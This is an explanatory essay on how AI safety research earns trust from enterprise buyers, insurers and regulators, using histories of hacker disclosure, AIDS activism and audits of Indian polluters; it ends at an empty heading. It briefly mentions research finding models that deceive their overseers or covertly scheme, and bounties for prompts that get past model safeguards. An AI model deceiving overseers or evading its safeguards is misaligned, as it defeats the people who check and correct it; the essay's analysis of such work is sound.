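# How AI safety ideas gain credibility with business customers and regulators

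## What businesses and regulators need before they trust a safety claim

AI safety research studies how artificial intelligence systems could cause serious harm and how people might prevent it. Its researchers work in AI companies, nonprofits, universities and a few government institutes. Few of them can put their findings into practice without the help of the companies that build AI, the public bodies that regulate it, and enterprise buyers, meaning large organisations that buy AI products through formal legal, security and purchasing reviews.

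Credibility is an audience's readiness to rely on a person's or organization's claims without checking each one, so it depends on the audience as well as the speaker. A bank's purchasing department may accept a vendor with a well-known certificate, even if that certificate doesn't persuade researchers. The same department may never have heard of a researcher whose peers read every new result, and wouldn't know how to use the results. Audiences differ because they face different consequences when they are wrong. A buyer may be sued, a regulator may lose in court, and a scientist may spend a year building on a false finding.

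### Standards, certificates and who does the checking

Buyers of ordinary goods have long faced a version of this problem. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains the terms that developed around it. An electric coffee pot can illustrate them.

A standard is a published set of requirements or guidelines against which someone can check a product, process or organisation. A standard for coffee pots, for example, might limit how hot the handle gets. If the manufacturer tests its own pot and declares that it passes, that is a first-party check. If a hotel chain tests a few pots before ordering five hundred, that is a second-party check, because the chain has a user's interest in the product. A third-party check comes from an independent body that "has no interest in transactions between the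 two parties", as an older NIST page, *Learn the Basics*, puts it. When that body formally states that the pot meets the standard, it has certified the pot. The hotel may not know whether the certifier is competent and impartial, so another organisation examines the certifier for both, which is called accreditation. Some schemes add surveillance, in which the certifier later takes pots from shops and tests them again.

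*Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) uses "assurance" broadly to mean measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy a system or organisation is. Safety checks on a coffee pot would count, and so would a frank report on its faults that gave no pass or fail. For AI, assurance includes audits, impact assessments and red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find harmful outputs). There is now an attempt in Britain to make AI assurance a profession.

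A certificate can be accurate without covering the risk a buyer cares about. Carnahan and Phelps observe that a standard for a coffee pot's cord does not help a buyer who is worried about the heating element. Some certificates cover only how a manufacturer runs its factory, not the product itself. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, is of this kind.

The manufacturer often chooses and pays the certifier, an arrangement known as auditee-pays. NIST, following the international vocabulary, would still call the certifier a third party. Groves and colleagues would call the audit second-party because the auditor has a contract with the audited company, although they admit that the distinction is less clear in practice. A third-party audit in NIST's sense is only as independent as the arrangements for choosing and paying the auditor.

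### How a large company buys an AI product

Suppose a bank wants an AI system that drafts replies to customers' complaints. Its security staff begin by sending the vendor a questionnaire, often a ready-made one such as the Standardized Information Gathering questionnaire, which its publisher says thousands of organisations rely on. Shared Assessments' *Coming Soon* announced that the September 2025 edition would refer to ISO/IEC 42001, so that buyers could assess a vendor's AI practices for fairness, transparency and accountability. The evidence at this step is the vendor's own answers and any certificates it can attach.

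A vendor's own account of its product can offer buyers little evidence. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines 39 completed copies of a 23-question form that American local governments gave AI vendors, and draws on interviews with 19 people on both sides. Vendors described the purpose of their products adequately, but 21 of the forms contained no performance results, and 18 of those 21 mentioned a measure such as accuracy without giving a figure. Twenty-two forms received the lowest mark for their answers about training data. Some vendors had understandable reasons for saying little: they feared that a competitor would obtain the form through a public-records request, or they had built on another company's model and could not see its training data. Officials often relied instead on ISO certificates and SOC 2 reports, in which an accountant examines how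 a company protects the data it holds. A bank may get fuller answers because it can promise confidentiality, which a city often cannot, but its vendors have the same incentive to use the form as marketing.

The bank's lawyers then want to know who bears which risk. *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts*, a guide from the law firm Morgan Lewis, advises them to settle who owns the outputs, whether the vendor may use the bank's data to improve its model, and who is responsible for regulatory penalties. An article in the National Law Review suggests asking the vendor for an indemnity, a promise to cover the customer's losses from biased or inaccurate outputs. If the vendor refuses, the article advises the customer to negotiate for bias detection or human review, so a safety measure can enter the contract as a substitute for the indemnity.

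Standard terms give the buyer less than the lawyers would like. Mack, in *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, compared a sample of AI vendors' contracts with the wider market for software sold as a service:

| Share of contracts that | AI vendors | Wider software market |
|---|---|---|
| cap the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| warrant that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
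| commit the vendor to all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| let the vendor use customer data beyond what the service needs | 92% | 63% |

The data came from one company's contract-certification platform, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. AI vendors' liability caps, which Mack emphasizes, are close to those of other vendors. AI vendors differ more in what they will promise about the product and about legal compliance. Buyers also don't always see the system work before signing. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024) describes cities that had to sign a contract before they could get past the vendor's paywall. It also describes a procurement specialist who asked vendors whether they would cover the city if someone sued it for bias.

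An ordinary liability insurance policy may cover an AI accident simply because no clause excludes it, but that is changing. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in July that insurers were filing with American state regulators to use standard clauses excluding harm from generative AI. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found 2,369 such exclusions filed across 49 states by the middle of 2026. Insurers may not apply every clause they file, and nobody will know how widely they do until policies come up for renewal.

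A company that wants cover must therefore persuade an underwriter, and underwriters have begun to ask about the system itself. Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026) mentions records of bias tests, procedures for human oversight, evaluation results and model cards, which are developers' summaries of what a model does and how well. Careless answers are dangerous because an insurer may later treat them as warranties and refuse a claim. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that insurers often underwrite AI policies by simulating how likely the system is to make errors, which amounts to an audit. Evidence about behaviour counts more here than at any other step in the purchase. The cover available is still modest for a large developer. The reinsurer Munich Re, for example, caps its policy for model errors at $50 million.

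When the contract comes up for renewal, the bank has its own record of wrong answers, outages and complaints, which it lacked at the start. It can also check whether the vendor's certificates are still valid and whether its insurer has changed the terms. Kuehnert and colleagues suggest that public agencies share their experience as purchasers, so that new buyers don't have to start with only the vendor's marketing.

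A paper showing that a model sometimes deceives the people overseeing it has no obvious place in the bank's review. The security staff's form has no question about such deception, and the lawyers can't tell from the paper who should pay if something goes wrong. The paper begins to matter to the bank once somebody turns its finding into a question on the form, a test with a pass mark, or a condition of insurance.

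### How a regulator comes to rely on a claim

A regulator has to defend its reasoning against people who oppose its rules. In the United States, Congress first gives an agency power over a subject. The agency publishes a proposed rule and the evidence for it, anyone may comment, and the agency must answer the serious objections when it issues the final version. A company that dislikes the rule can sue, and judges then decide whether the agency stayed within its legal powers and whether its reasoning connects the evidence to the rule. Other countries order the stages differently, but consultation and some form of court challenge are common.

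A dispute over American car safety shows how evidence on the public record can constrain a regulator. In 1977 the Department of Transportation required new cars to have automatic restraints, either airbags or belts that fasten themselves. In 1981, under a new administration, the department's road safety agency rescinded the requirement before it took effect, and insurers sued. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled, in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, that the agency had not justified the reversal. It had never considered requiring airbags alone, although its own earlier findings supported them. Because those findings were public, judges could hold a new government to them, which they could not have done with private advice to the previous transport secretary.

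A regulator needs a claim it can publish, with a method that a hostile expert could repeat and a threshold that inspectors could apply equally to every company. A finding made under a confidentiality agreement may be sound but still hard for a regulator to use.

Regulators also hand much of the checking to others. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, which requires independent testing of children's products and enforces this with penalties and recalls. The Federal Communications Commission approves private bodies to certify radio transmitters, then requires them to retest samples. A supplier's own declaration is generally enough when the risk is low, penalties are adequate, or someone can take faulty products off the market. The last condition is hard to meet for AI models that anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies.

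Governments may not want to regulate, however strong the evidence. In July 2025 Groves and colleagues described a turn towards deregulation: Britain's prime minister was pressing regulators to support growth, the Trump administration had ordered a review of rules that might hold back American competitiveness, and congressional leaders had tried and failed to stop the states from making AI policy for ten years. The assurance professionals they interviewed expected regulation to drive demand for their work, but thought market forces might too. A safety claim depends less on who wins the next election if buyers or insurers also care about it.

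### Where AI safety research starts from

Much AI safety research developed largely apart from businesses and regulators. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a field with its own training programmes, funders and places to publish. Many researchers post their findings on preprint servers or on LessWrong, a discussion forum. The Alignment Forum is more selective, and authors need "significant trust" from existing members to join, not just a job in the field. Much of the money comes from donors close to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement. One of them, Coefficient Giving, has provided more than $205 million for AI work since January 2024 and is also Transformer's main funder.

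Researchers, grantmakers and company staff also share offices, friends and sometimes homes in a handful of cities. The founder of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used to work at one of the leading AI companies. Transformer's sources thought people mostly handled these ties in good faith. But purchasing officers who expect an independent checker to have no stake in the sale will notice them, and so will campaigners who prefer to pressure the companies from outside.

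AI safety researchers rely partly on knowing one another, where people elsewhere would rely on certificates. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues (2024), which found that the community depends heavily on trust and reputation. This is quick and works among people who know one another, but it gives outsiders nothing to inspect. It may also let errors through. Transformer quotes researchers who fear that studies of "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues its own aims, over-interpret their results, partly because a small, overlapping group of authors writes most of them.

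Differences in subject matter add to the distance. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) contrast AI safety, which focuses on deceptive systems and existential risk, with AI ethics, which studies present-day harms under headings such as fairness, accountability and transparency. Shared Assessments chose the same three words for its questionnaire. Buyers seem to have adopted the vocabulary of AI ethics, which covers harms they can already be sued for. The two research communities also mostly work separately. Among researchers with at least two papers at twelve major conferences between 2020 and 2025, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community.

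Defenders of the field reply that it had little choice. Academics long treated worries about existential risk as fringe, public funders had little interest in them, and the most capable models were held by companies. Peer review was slow and, in computer science, often poor. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Machine learning as a whole has moved to preprints for much the same reasons.

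Others deny that the field is so cut off. Readers replying to Transformer pointed to a £15 million British government grant round in which the funders could pay for only half the projects they wanted to support, and said that most participants in MATS, a large training programme, publish at mainstream conferences. One called the criticism a few years out of date. These comments are unsigned, but there is firmer evidence for their view. Roytburg and Miller counted 2,874 papers purely on safety at the twelve conferences they studied, almost as many as the 2,959 on ethics, and *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) describes how the field has widened in response to its critics to include technical governance and the safety of whole systems. But Roytburg and Miller's definition of safety includes robustness, which many researchers study without any interest in existential risk. Their count also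 leaves out preprints, so it doesn't show how much work never reaches a conference.

The field's speed is a fair explanation for how it developed, but that explanation does not help a regulator who must defend a rule in court. Closer links with universities would help the regulator, because published methods and independent replications can go on the record. They would help a bank much less, because its purchasing staff do not read conference papers.

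Four questions help explain any attempt to earn this kind of trust. What did people offer as proof, such as an argument, a demonstration, a test result or a certificate? Who accepted it? Who paid for the checking, the organisation being examined or someone else? Did anything become safer? The last question needs separate evidence, because the number of certificates issued or laws passed doesn't answer it.

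## How security hackers and AIDS activists came to be trusted

In the late 1980s and the 1990s, two groups of Americans without the usual credentials persuaded powerful institutions to rely on them. Computer hackers, whom companies and newspapers often treated as criminals, became paid security advisers to large corporations. AIDS activists, few of them scientists, won seats on the government committees that planned drug trials. Both groups negotiated privately with the institutions they were publicly attacking.

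### How hackers made software flaws hard to deny

In the 1980s, hackers used dial-in bulletin boards to swap tips on breaking into computers. Goerzen and Coleman's *Hacking Security* describes how some of them changed course in the mid-1990s, after a wave of arrests, and began telling software companies about the flaws they found. The companies often replied that a flaw was "theoretical" and that the only real danger came from hackers. Goerzen and Coleman's 2022 history, *Wearing Many Hats*, draws on archives and dozens of interviews. It traces the hackers' later standing to their efforts to make publishing security flaws normal and to remake their own image. A short review on the Shostack + Friends Blog, by someone who was present for much of this, praises the history and corrects it only on a side issue, the early work of privacy activists against surveillance.

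Much of the publishing happened on Bugtraq, a mailing list that Scott Chasin founded in November 1993. Administrators could already read advisories from the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University, but its staff processed each report first and sometimes left out the details. Bugtraq had no moderator until June 1995, so anyone could post a flaw in full. A University of Florida mathematician thanked the first poster for "exactly the information I wanted to see". People wrote in from NASA addresses as well as from hackers' own domains. In *From subversives to CEOs*, Goerzen and Coleman call the list a trading zone where hackers could earn other technologists' trust.

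Full disclosure, as its supporters called it, means publishing a flaw in enough detail for others to test it, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. Supporters argued that underground attackers often knew the method already, that administrators needed the details to check their own systems, and that vendors would act only under public pressure. Opponents answered that publication also taught attackers who had not known, and that pressuring vendors this way amounted to extortion. Which side was right about a particular flaw depended on how many attackers already knew of it and how quickly administrators could respond. But full disclosure clearly helped an unknown hacker with a strange name, because readers could run the code and see whether it worked instead of having to trust its author.

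Microsoft became the main target. It was selling its Windows NT operating system to businesses as a more secure alternative to Unix. In March 1997 a programmer named Jeremy Allison released pwdump, a tool that let anyone with administrator access copy every user's password in scrambled form. Microsoft denied that this was a flaw in NT and told customers to protect their administrator accounts. L0pht, a hacker group that met in a Boston loft, offered a tool called L0phtCrack that recovered the passwords themselves. *'Microsoft Was Freaking Out'* (Fisher, 2018) credits the tool to two members, Mudge (Peiter Zatko) and Dildog (Christien Rioux). An administrator who used L0phtCrack to retrieve a forgotten password would also see how poorly Windows protected all the others.

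That summer Microsoft employees met Mudge and two other critics over dinner in Las Vegas, between two hacker conferences. One guest thought the dinner was a good first effort, but Mudge said he had nearly walked out after seven minutes. Microsoft's marketing director for NT then told a trade newspaper that hackers "do a service". L0pht kept up the attack anyway, and within weeks announced a new version of L0phtCrack in a long message full of insults and technical detail.

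Another group, the Cult of the Dead Cow, released Back Orifice, which let one person control someone else's Windows computer remotely, with or without consent. *Hackers open door to Windows* (McKay, 2002) reports more than 500,000 downloads of the first version and describes antivirus companies rushing to Las Vegas for a copy of the second. The program drew far more attention than a technical advisory would have. It also gave intruders a ready-made tool, and the download figure doesn't measure how many people used it that way.

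### Hats, senators and customers

Hackers also worked on how others saw them. They talked to journalists, and some dropped their handles for their real names so that they could take credit for their work. They called themselves black hats if they broke in to do damage, white hats if they cooperated with vendors and stayed within the law, and gray hats if they fell in between. The gray hat label suited L0pht, whose members probed products without permission but said they did it for the users. These labels let a company tell its lawyers which kind of hacker it was hiring. Berkman Klein Center's *Security by Spectacle*, which introduces a talk on the history, lists this vocabulary beside the sensational tools as a source of the hackers' legitimacy.

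On May 19, 1998, seven members of L0pht testified before a Senate committee under handles such as Mudge, Space Rogue and Weld Pond. National Security Archive (2019) calls it the Senate's first hearing on cybersecurity. The hackers said that technology companies had no reason to care about security because failure cost them nothing. According to The Washington Post (2015), Mudge added that any of the seven could take down the internet with 30 minutes of typing. The senators could not test that claim the way an administrator could test L0phtCrack, so they relied on the reputation the group had earned elsewhere. The hearing did more for the hackers' standing than for public policy. The Daily Herald reprinted the Post's story as *In 1998, these hackers said the Internet would become a security disaster*, with a headline that ended "Nobody listened".

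Businesses were more receptive. In 2000 L0pht merged with @stake, a new security consultancy that advertised its hackers. Media Factory's *Odd jobs* (2009) says @stake hoped to attract Fortune 1,000 companies and online retailers. Mudge, by then a vice president, explained that an audit started with machines that were running "a little too smoothly", because a careful intruder keeps a captured computer in good order to avoid notice. His team then examined the website's code, since automated checks were no longer enough. Customers were buying the hackers' experience of breaking in from a firm that their purchasing departments could sign a contract with.

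Microsoft also changed its attitude to hackers. In 2002 Bill Gates declared security the company's highest priority, and Microsoft then hired former critics and their colleagues. A L0pht member described the new policy to Goerzen and Coleman as "If you can't beat them, hire them". One of those hired was Window Snyder, who had worked at @stake and who started BlueHat, a conference that brought hackers in to meet Microsoft's staff.

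It is hard to say how much of this change the hackers caused. The internet boom and fears about the year 2000 bug had raised demand for security, and the attacks of September 2001 raised it again. The Code Red and Nimda worms hit Microsoft's customers that same year. Goerzen and Coleman seem right to make the more limited claim that without the hackers' earlier campaign, companies and governments might not have seen them as experts when the demand arrived.

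### The rules that replaced the fight

Hackers and vendors gradually agreed on a compromise called coordinated disclosure. The finder reports a flaw privately, which gives the vendor time to confirm it and prepare a fix. Once customers can install the fix, the finder publishes the flaw and gets credit. The arrangement works because the finder can still publish if the vendor stalls. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, has made this threat routine since 2014 by giving vendors a standard 90-day deadline.

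In a bug bounty, a vendor pays outsiders for finding flaws, and pays more for more serious ones. It publishes a list of systems they may test and promises not to sue those who follow the rules. The browser company Netscape offered a bounty in 1995, but Microsoft did not start paying for flaws until 2013. As with many certificates, the company being examined pays for the checking. The payment biases the result less, however, because the finder earns nothing for a favourable report and anyone can reproduce a real flaw. The vendor can still influence the result by choosing which systems and which kinds of flaw qualify.

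Goerzen and Coleman recount a 2019 speech in which Alex Stamos, a former @stake employee who had been Facebook's chief security officer, told security researchers that they had devoted their careers to a small part of the problem. He said that most people harmed by technology suffer from what the industry calls abuse, such as harassment or disinformation, in which the product works as designed. Goerzen and Coleman add that companies rarely pay their security staff to treat the business model as the flaw.

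Joining the industry also made it harder for hackers to criticise it. At the time of the merger, L0pht promised to go on publishing its findings as a "Consumer Reports style organization", according to Slashdot's *L0pht Gives FAQ of @Stake Merger*, referring to an American magazine that tests products and takes no advertising from their makers. @stake, however, had clients, including Microsoft. In September 2003 Dan Geer, @stake's chief technology officer, published *CyberInsecurity* with six co-authors. It argued that the world's dependence on Microsoft's software was dangerous because one attack could spread to nearly every computer. A trade association that had long opposed Microsoft released the report. Within days @stake announced that Geer no longer worked there, and said that it had not approved the report and did not share its views. Microsoft denied any part in the decision. Even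 if that is true, @stake's other employees had learned that they could lose their jobs for criticising a major client.

Some hackers refused the bargain from the start. In the early 2000s, a loose movement called anti-security argued that publishing flaws mostly helped the security business, and that the underground should keep its knowledge to itself. Its members broke into white hats' computers so often that professionals came to see it as a rite of passage. Other hackers used their skills for political protest, or for groups such as Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, which investigates governments that spy on dissidents. Goerzen and Coleman think hackers who went into industry lost their "oppositional edge", and that outsiders like these now have to supply it.

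### How AIDS activists learned to argue about trials

AIDS activists needed to change a regulator and a research system. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a drug. Small Phase I trials mainly test safety, and larger Phase II trials test whether the drug works, often by giving some patients a placebo (a dummy pill). The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and led by Anthony Fauci, ran a network of AIDS trials. For someone dying of AIDS in the mid-1980s, joining a trial was often the only legal way to get a promising drug, and they might get the placebo instead.

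Activists founded the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, or ACT UP, in New York in 1987. Its members were angry and good at attracting cameras, but they also had advantages that many patients' groups lack. *Impure Science* (1996), by the sociologist Steven Epstein, cites a survey of 413 members of the New York chapter, of whom 80% were men, 78% were white and 35% had done some postgraduate study. Epstein interviewed both activists and researchers, and *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) identifies four tactics that activists who specialised in treatments used to make themselves credible.

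AIDS activists began by learning the scientific vocabulary. Mark Harrington, a writer who had studied German art and film, stayed up one night listing the words he didn't understand, and the list grew into a fifty-page glossary for ACT UP. Brenda Lein in San Francisco took home a foot-high stack of papers on one drug and read it about ten times before it made sense. The virologist Douglas Richman said he would have punished a medical student for the inaccuracies in Harrington's first talk to researchers, but later came to regard him as a sophisticated contributor. Once activists could discuss the evidence, researchers were bound by their own professional habits to answer an argument on its merits, even from a woman with a mohawk and seven earrings in one ear.

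The AIDS activists also presented themselves as the voice of patients. This was only partly true, since they were more radical than most gay men and did not resemble many of the drug users, women and people with haemophilia who had the virus. One former activist later said that she had represented activists, not people with AIDS. But researchers needed patients to join trials and follow the instructions, and came to believe that the activists could help or hinder this. Epstein, using a term from the sociologist Bruno Latour, calls the activists an "obligatory passage point" between researchers and the trials they wanted to run.

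Activists combined moral and scientific arguments where they could. Early trials enrolled mostly middle-class white men. Activists said this unfairly denied other patients the chance of treatment and was also poor science, because a result from one group might not hold for everyone who would take the drug. Some biostatisticians agreed, and researchers who wanted a uniform group of subjects now had to answer both objections.

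Finally, the activists took a side in a dispute that doctors were already having about how to run trials. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein, an authority on clinical trials at Yale, had distinguished "fastidious" trials, which use similar patients under tight controls, from "pragmatic" trials, which accept the mixed patients and treatments of ordinary practice. Activists favored pragmatic trials. They could point to Terry Sutton, who was going blind from an infection and could not enter a trial of one drug for it because he had already taken another. His roommate was putting off treatment to stay eligible for a later trial. Rules meant to keep the data clean were giving patients a reason to avoid treatment or to lie.

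Martin Delaney, a business consultant who founded the San Francisco group Project Inform, pressed this argument at a meeting of infectious disease specialists in 1988. He said patients were bribing their way into studies, taking other drugs in secret, and pooling their pills so that nobody got only placebo. He argued that if researchers let patients get experimental drugs elsewhere, those who still volunteered would be more likely to follow the rules. This appealed to the researchers' interests, though Delaney may have exaggerated the cheating. In a later trial of AZT, the first approved AIDS drug, researchers tested the blood of patients on placebo for the drug and found very little sharing.

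### From the FDA's front door to its committees

On October 11, 1988, more than a thousand demonstrators surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Rockville, Maryland, some lying down with mock tombstones that blamed the agency for their deaths. Police arrested about two hundred people. The New York chapter had prepared a 35-page handbook on drug approval and a short list of demands for reporters, including access to drugs that had passed Phase I and an end to placebo trials. Two weeks later, a much smaller group of activists met FDA officials. David Barr, a lawyer in the group, told Epstein that they set aside the forty demands and chose about five issues that suited the officials in the room. After demonstrating the size of their support at the protest, the activists showed at the meeting that they knew the subject.

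The FDA had already begun to make concessions. In July 1988 it had allowed patients to import small amounts of unapproved AIDS drugs for their own use. Conservatives who wanted less regulation of drug companies were also pressing the agency, so activists can't take all the credit for the changes that followed.

One of their successes came from running trials themselves. In 1987 activists asked Fauci to recommend pentamidine to prevent a pneumonia that was killing many people with AIDS, and he refused because there was no proof it worked. While NIAID's own trial was still delayed in planning, a network of San Francisco doctors decided to test the drug, as did a New York group in which people with AIDS helped choose and design studies. FDA staff inspected the New York group's methods and paperwork. In 1989 the agency approved the treatment, the first time it had approved any drug solely on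 data from community-based research.

The same year, Fauci adopted a proposal by Jim Eigo and other New York activists that became known as the parallel track. It let patients who couldn't or didn't want to join a Phase II trial get the drug free while the trial went on. In 1992 the FDA formalised accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug based on an early sign that it works, such as a rise in the immune cells that the virus destroys. The company must then complete studies of whether patients live longer or stay healthier.

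Activists next asked for a say in which drugs the government tested. In May 1990 about a thousand people protested at the NIH, and police arrested 82. Peter Staley of ACT UP had suggested warning Fauci over dinner beforehand. Many researchers on NIAID's trial committees did not want activists at their meetings, but Fauci overruled them. He opened all the meetings and gave each of the 22 members of a new community group a regular seat on a committee. According to one account that Epstein cites, he wanted the activists to tone down their rhetoric in return.

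### The split between street and committee

The seats divided the movement. Some members had learned to discuss virology with professors, while others had not had the chance. Epstein, borrowing terms from another study of ACT UP, describes a split between "lay expert" and "lay lay" activists. The lay experts were mostly white, well-educated men, like the researchers. Women in ACT UP had needed a sit-in to get a meeting with NIAID, and some of them proposed that everyone stop meeting officials for six months. Harrington, who had spent years demanding to be included, could not believe it. In January 1992 he and others left to form the Treatment Action Group (TAG).

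They kept protesting at first. The Treatment Action Group's *TAG at Ten* records that five days after the group's press debut, eight members chained themselves to trucks outside a drug company over the price of a medicine. But Sarah Schulman, a historian of ACT UP, believes their departure heralded ACT UP's decline, according to a review published by Schneps Media. POZ, a magazine for people with HIV, quotes Larry Kramer, one of ACT UP's founders, advising French activists to "stay on the outside" and not become substitute researchers. The Treatment Action Group instead attributes the tension to its members having won more power than other parts of ACT UP, and to people asking why there was still no cure.

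Working inside also changed what the experts believed. By 1994 TAG was warning that accelerated approval might encourage companies to produce more mediocre drugs, and that some companies weren't carrying out the studies they had promised. It wanted large trials that would show whether patients lived longer. San Francisco activists, who answered calls from patients desperate for new drugs, accused TAG of thinking like scientists and forgetting those patients.

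Both sides could cite the drugs' record. An advisory committee had voted five to two for ddI in 1991, mainly on immune-cell counts, and later trial results supported the decision. AZT showed the risk of relying on early results. In a trial of about 1,500 people without symptoms, 33 patients on placebo developed AIDS within about a year, compared with 11 in an equally large group on a low dose. The FDA widened its approval to cover such patients, but a 1994 follow-up found that the benefit faded and that starting early did not help people live longer. Activists could also be wrong about a trial. ACT UP's Women's Caucus denounced a study of AZT in pregnant women as unethical and bad science, but the study later showed that the drug cut the share of babies infected from more than a quarter to 8%.

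Activism clearly made experimental drugs easier to get and trials more open to the people who would use their results. Whether it made patients safer overall is harder to establish, because we can't know how the epidemic would have gone under the old rules. In 1996, combinations that included a new class of drugs began to cut AIDS deaths steeply, and the patients who got them first gained the most from fast approval.

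### What each group could withhold

Hackers controlled knowledge of security flaws. If a vendor ignored them, they might publish a flaw on Bugtraq, and the vendor's customers could confirm the report the same day. AIDS activists had leverage over whether patients joined trials and followed the rules, but it was slower and less certain. They could not quickly prove that a pragmatic trial was better, so they had to learn enough science to win the argument and bring enough people to make officials listen.

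This difference helps to explain what each institution gave in return. A company could hire people who knew about flaws and later dismiss them. NIAID could not hire the patients, so it shared some of its decisions with people who claimed to speak for them. Geer's case shows the risk of hiring critics, since a paid expert depends on the people he may need to criticise. The committee members were harder to silence, but they became less like the people who had sent them as they learned more.

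AI safety researchers who find a way around a model's safeguards are in much the same position as the hackers, because others can test their findings. AI protest groups have less obvious leverage than the AIDS activists had, because a developer does not need their members' cooperation the way NIAID needed trial participants.

### Reporting flaws in AI models

Even with ordinary software, people who find security flaws often don't know where to report them. In *Inside the Mind of a Hacker* (2026), a survey by the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, 65% of hackers said they had kept a flaw to themselves because there was no clear way to report it. Bugcrowd sells reporting channels, so it has an interest in that result. AI adds other difficulties. A model may give a dangerous answer only once in fifty attempts, and there may be no faulty line of code for an engineer to correct. The same trick also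 often works on several companies' models.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes adapting the system for reporting software security flaws to AI models. People who find a flaw would use a standard form to identify the model, explain how to reproduce the behaviour and record how serious and common it is. Developers would accept reports of unsafe or discriminatory behaviour as well as security holes, and would promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith. A coordination centre would pass each report to every company that might have the same flaw, much as emergency response teams already do for software. The promise matters because testing a model's safeguards can break its terms of use, and the developer can close the tester's account. Evaluators whom the developer has invited don't face that risk.

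AI companies have adopted the bounty more readily than the rest of the bargain between hackers and software vendors. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would get one of its models to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers that its safeguards should block. Applicants needed OpenAI's approval and had to sign a confidentiality agreement. Secrecy makes sense for instructions that could help someone make a weapon, but it also removes the threat of publication that made software vendors keep their side of the bargain. A finder who has signed such an agreement can't warn a bank that uses the model, or give a regulator evidence to put on the public record. A coordination centre could help if it had the right to publish that a flaw exists, how severe it is and whether the developer has fixed it, while keeping the prompt secret.

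## Who pays the auditor: an experiment in India and the record of financial auditing

A bug bounty rewards people for reporting problems, but an auditor paid by the company it audits may lose that client and put off others by reporting a serious one. Licences and codes of conduct are supposed to outweigh this pressure, but outsiders rarely know what an honest audit would have found, so they can't tell whether these safeguards work. A group of economists working in the Indian state of Gujarat found a way to check.

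### Pollution audits in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which regulates about 20,000 industrial plants. Since 1996 a court-ordered scheme had required highly polluting plants to submit an audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's air and wastewater, and sent a report to the plant and the board.

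Under the scheme, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements. The board had so little faith in the reports that it barely reviewed them.

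The experiment covered all 473 plants that came under this part of the scheme in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to new rules and left the other 240 under the ordinary ones. Each of the 233 had to use an auditor whom the researchers picked at random. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

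The colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants audited under the ordinary rules. Auditors had reported that 93% of those plants met the limit for airborne particles, with 73% in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found that 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report compliance. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more violations under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from better firms joining the experiment. Some false reporting continued. For airborne particles, auditors still put 39% of readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

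About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also polluting less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the difference was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations, although the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were real.

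The dirtiest plants cut pollution the most, while the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This fits how the board punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over.

The experiment can't show how much each of the four changes contributed, because the plants received them together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which is some evidence that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee without doing a better audit. Re-checks would achieve little if plants could still choose a lenient auditor, and a randomly assigned auditor who was paid too little would still skip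 measurements. A reformer who copies only the central pool therefore can't count on the same results.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. They caution that the re-checkers might collude with the auditors over time. Gujarat later changed its scheme to reduce conflicts of interest, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). India's national audit rules of 2025 assign auditors to plants at random and forbid them from having financial ties to the plants they audit, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. The rules leave the method of payment to later guidelines.

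### Enron's auditor and the credit raters

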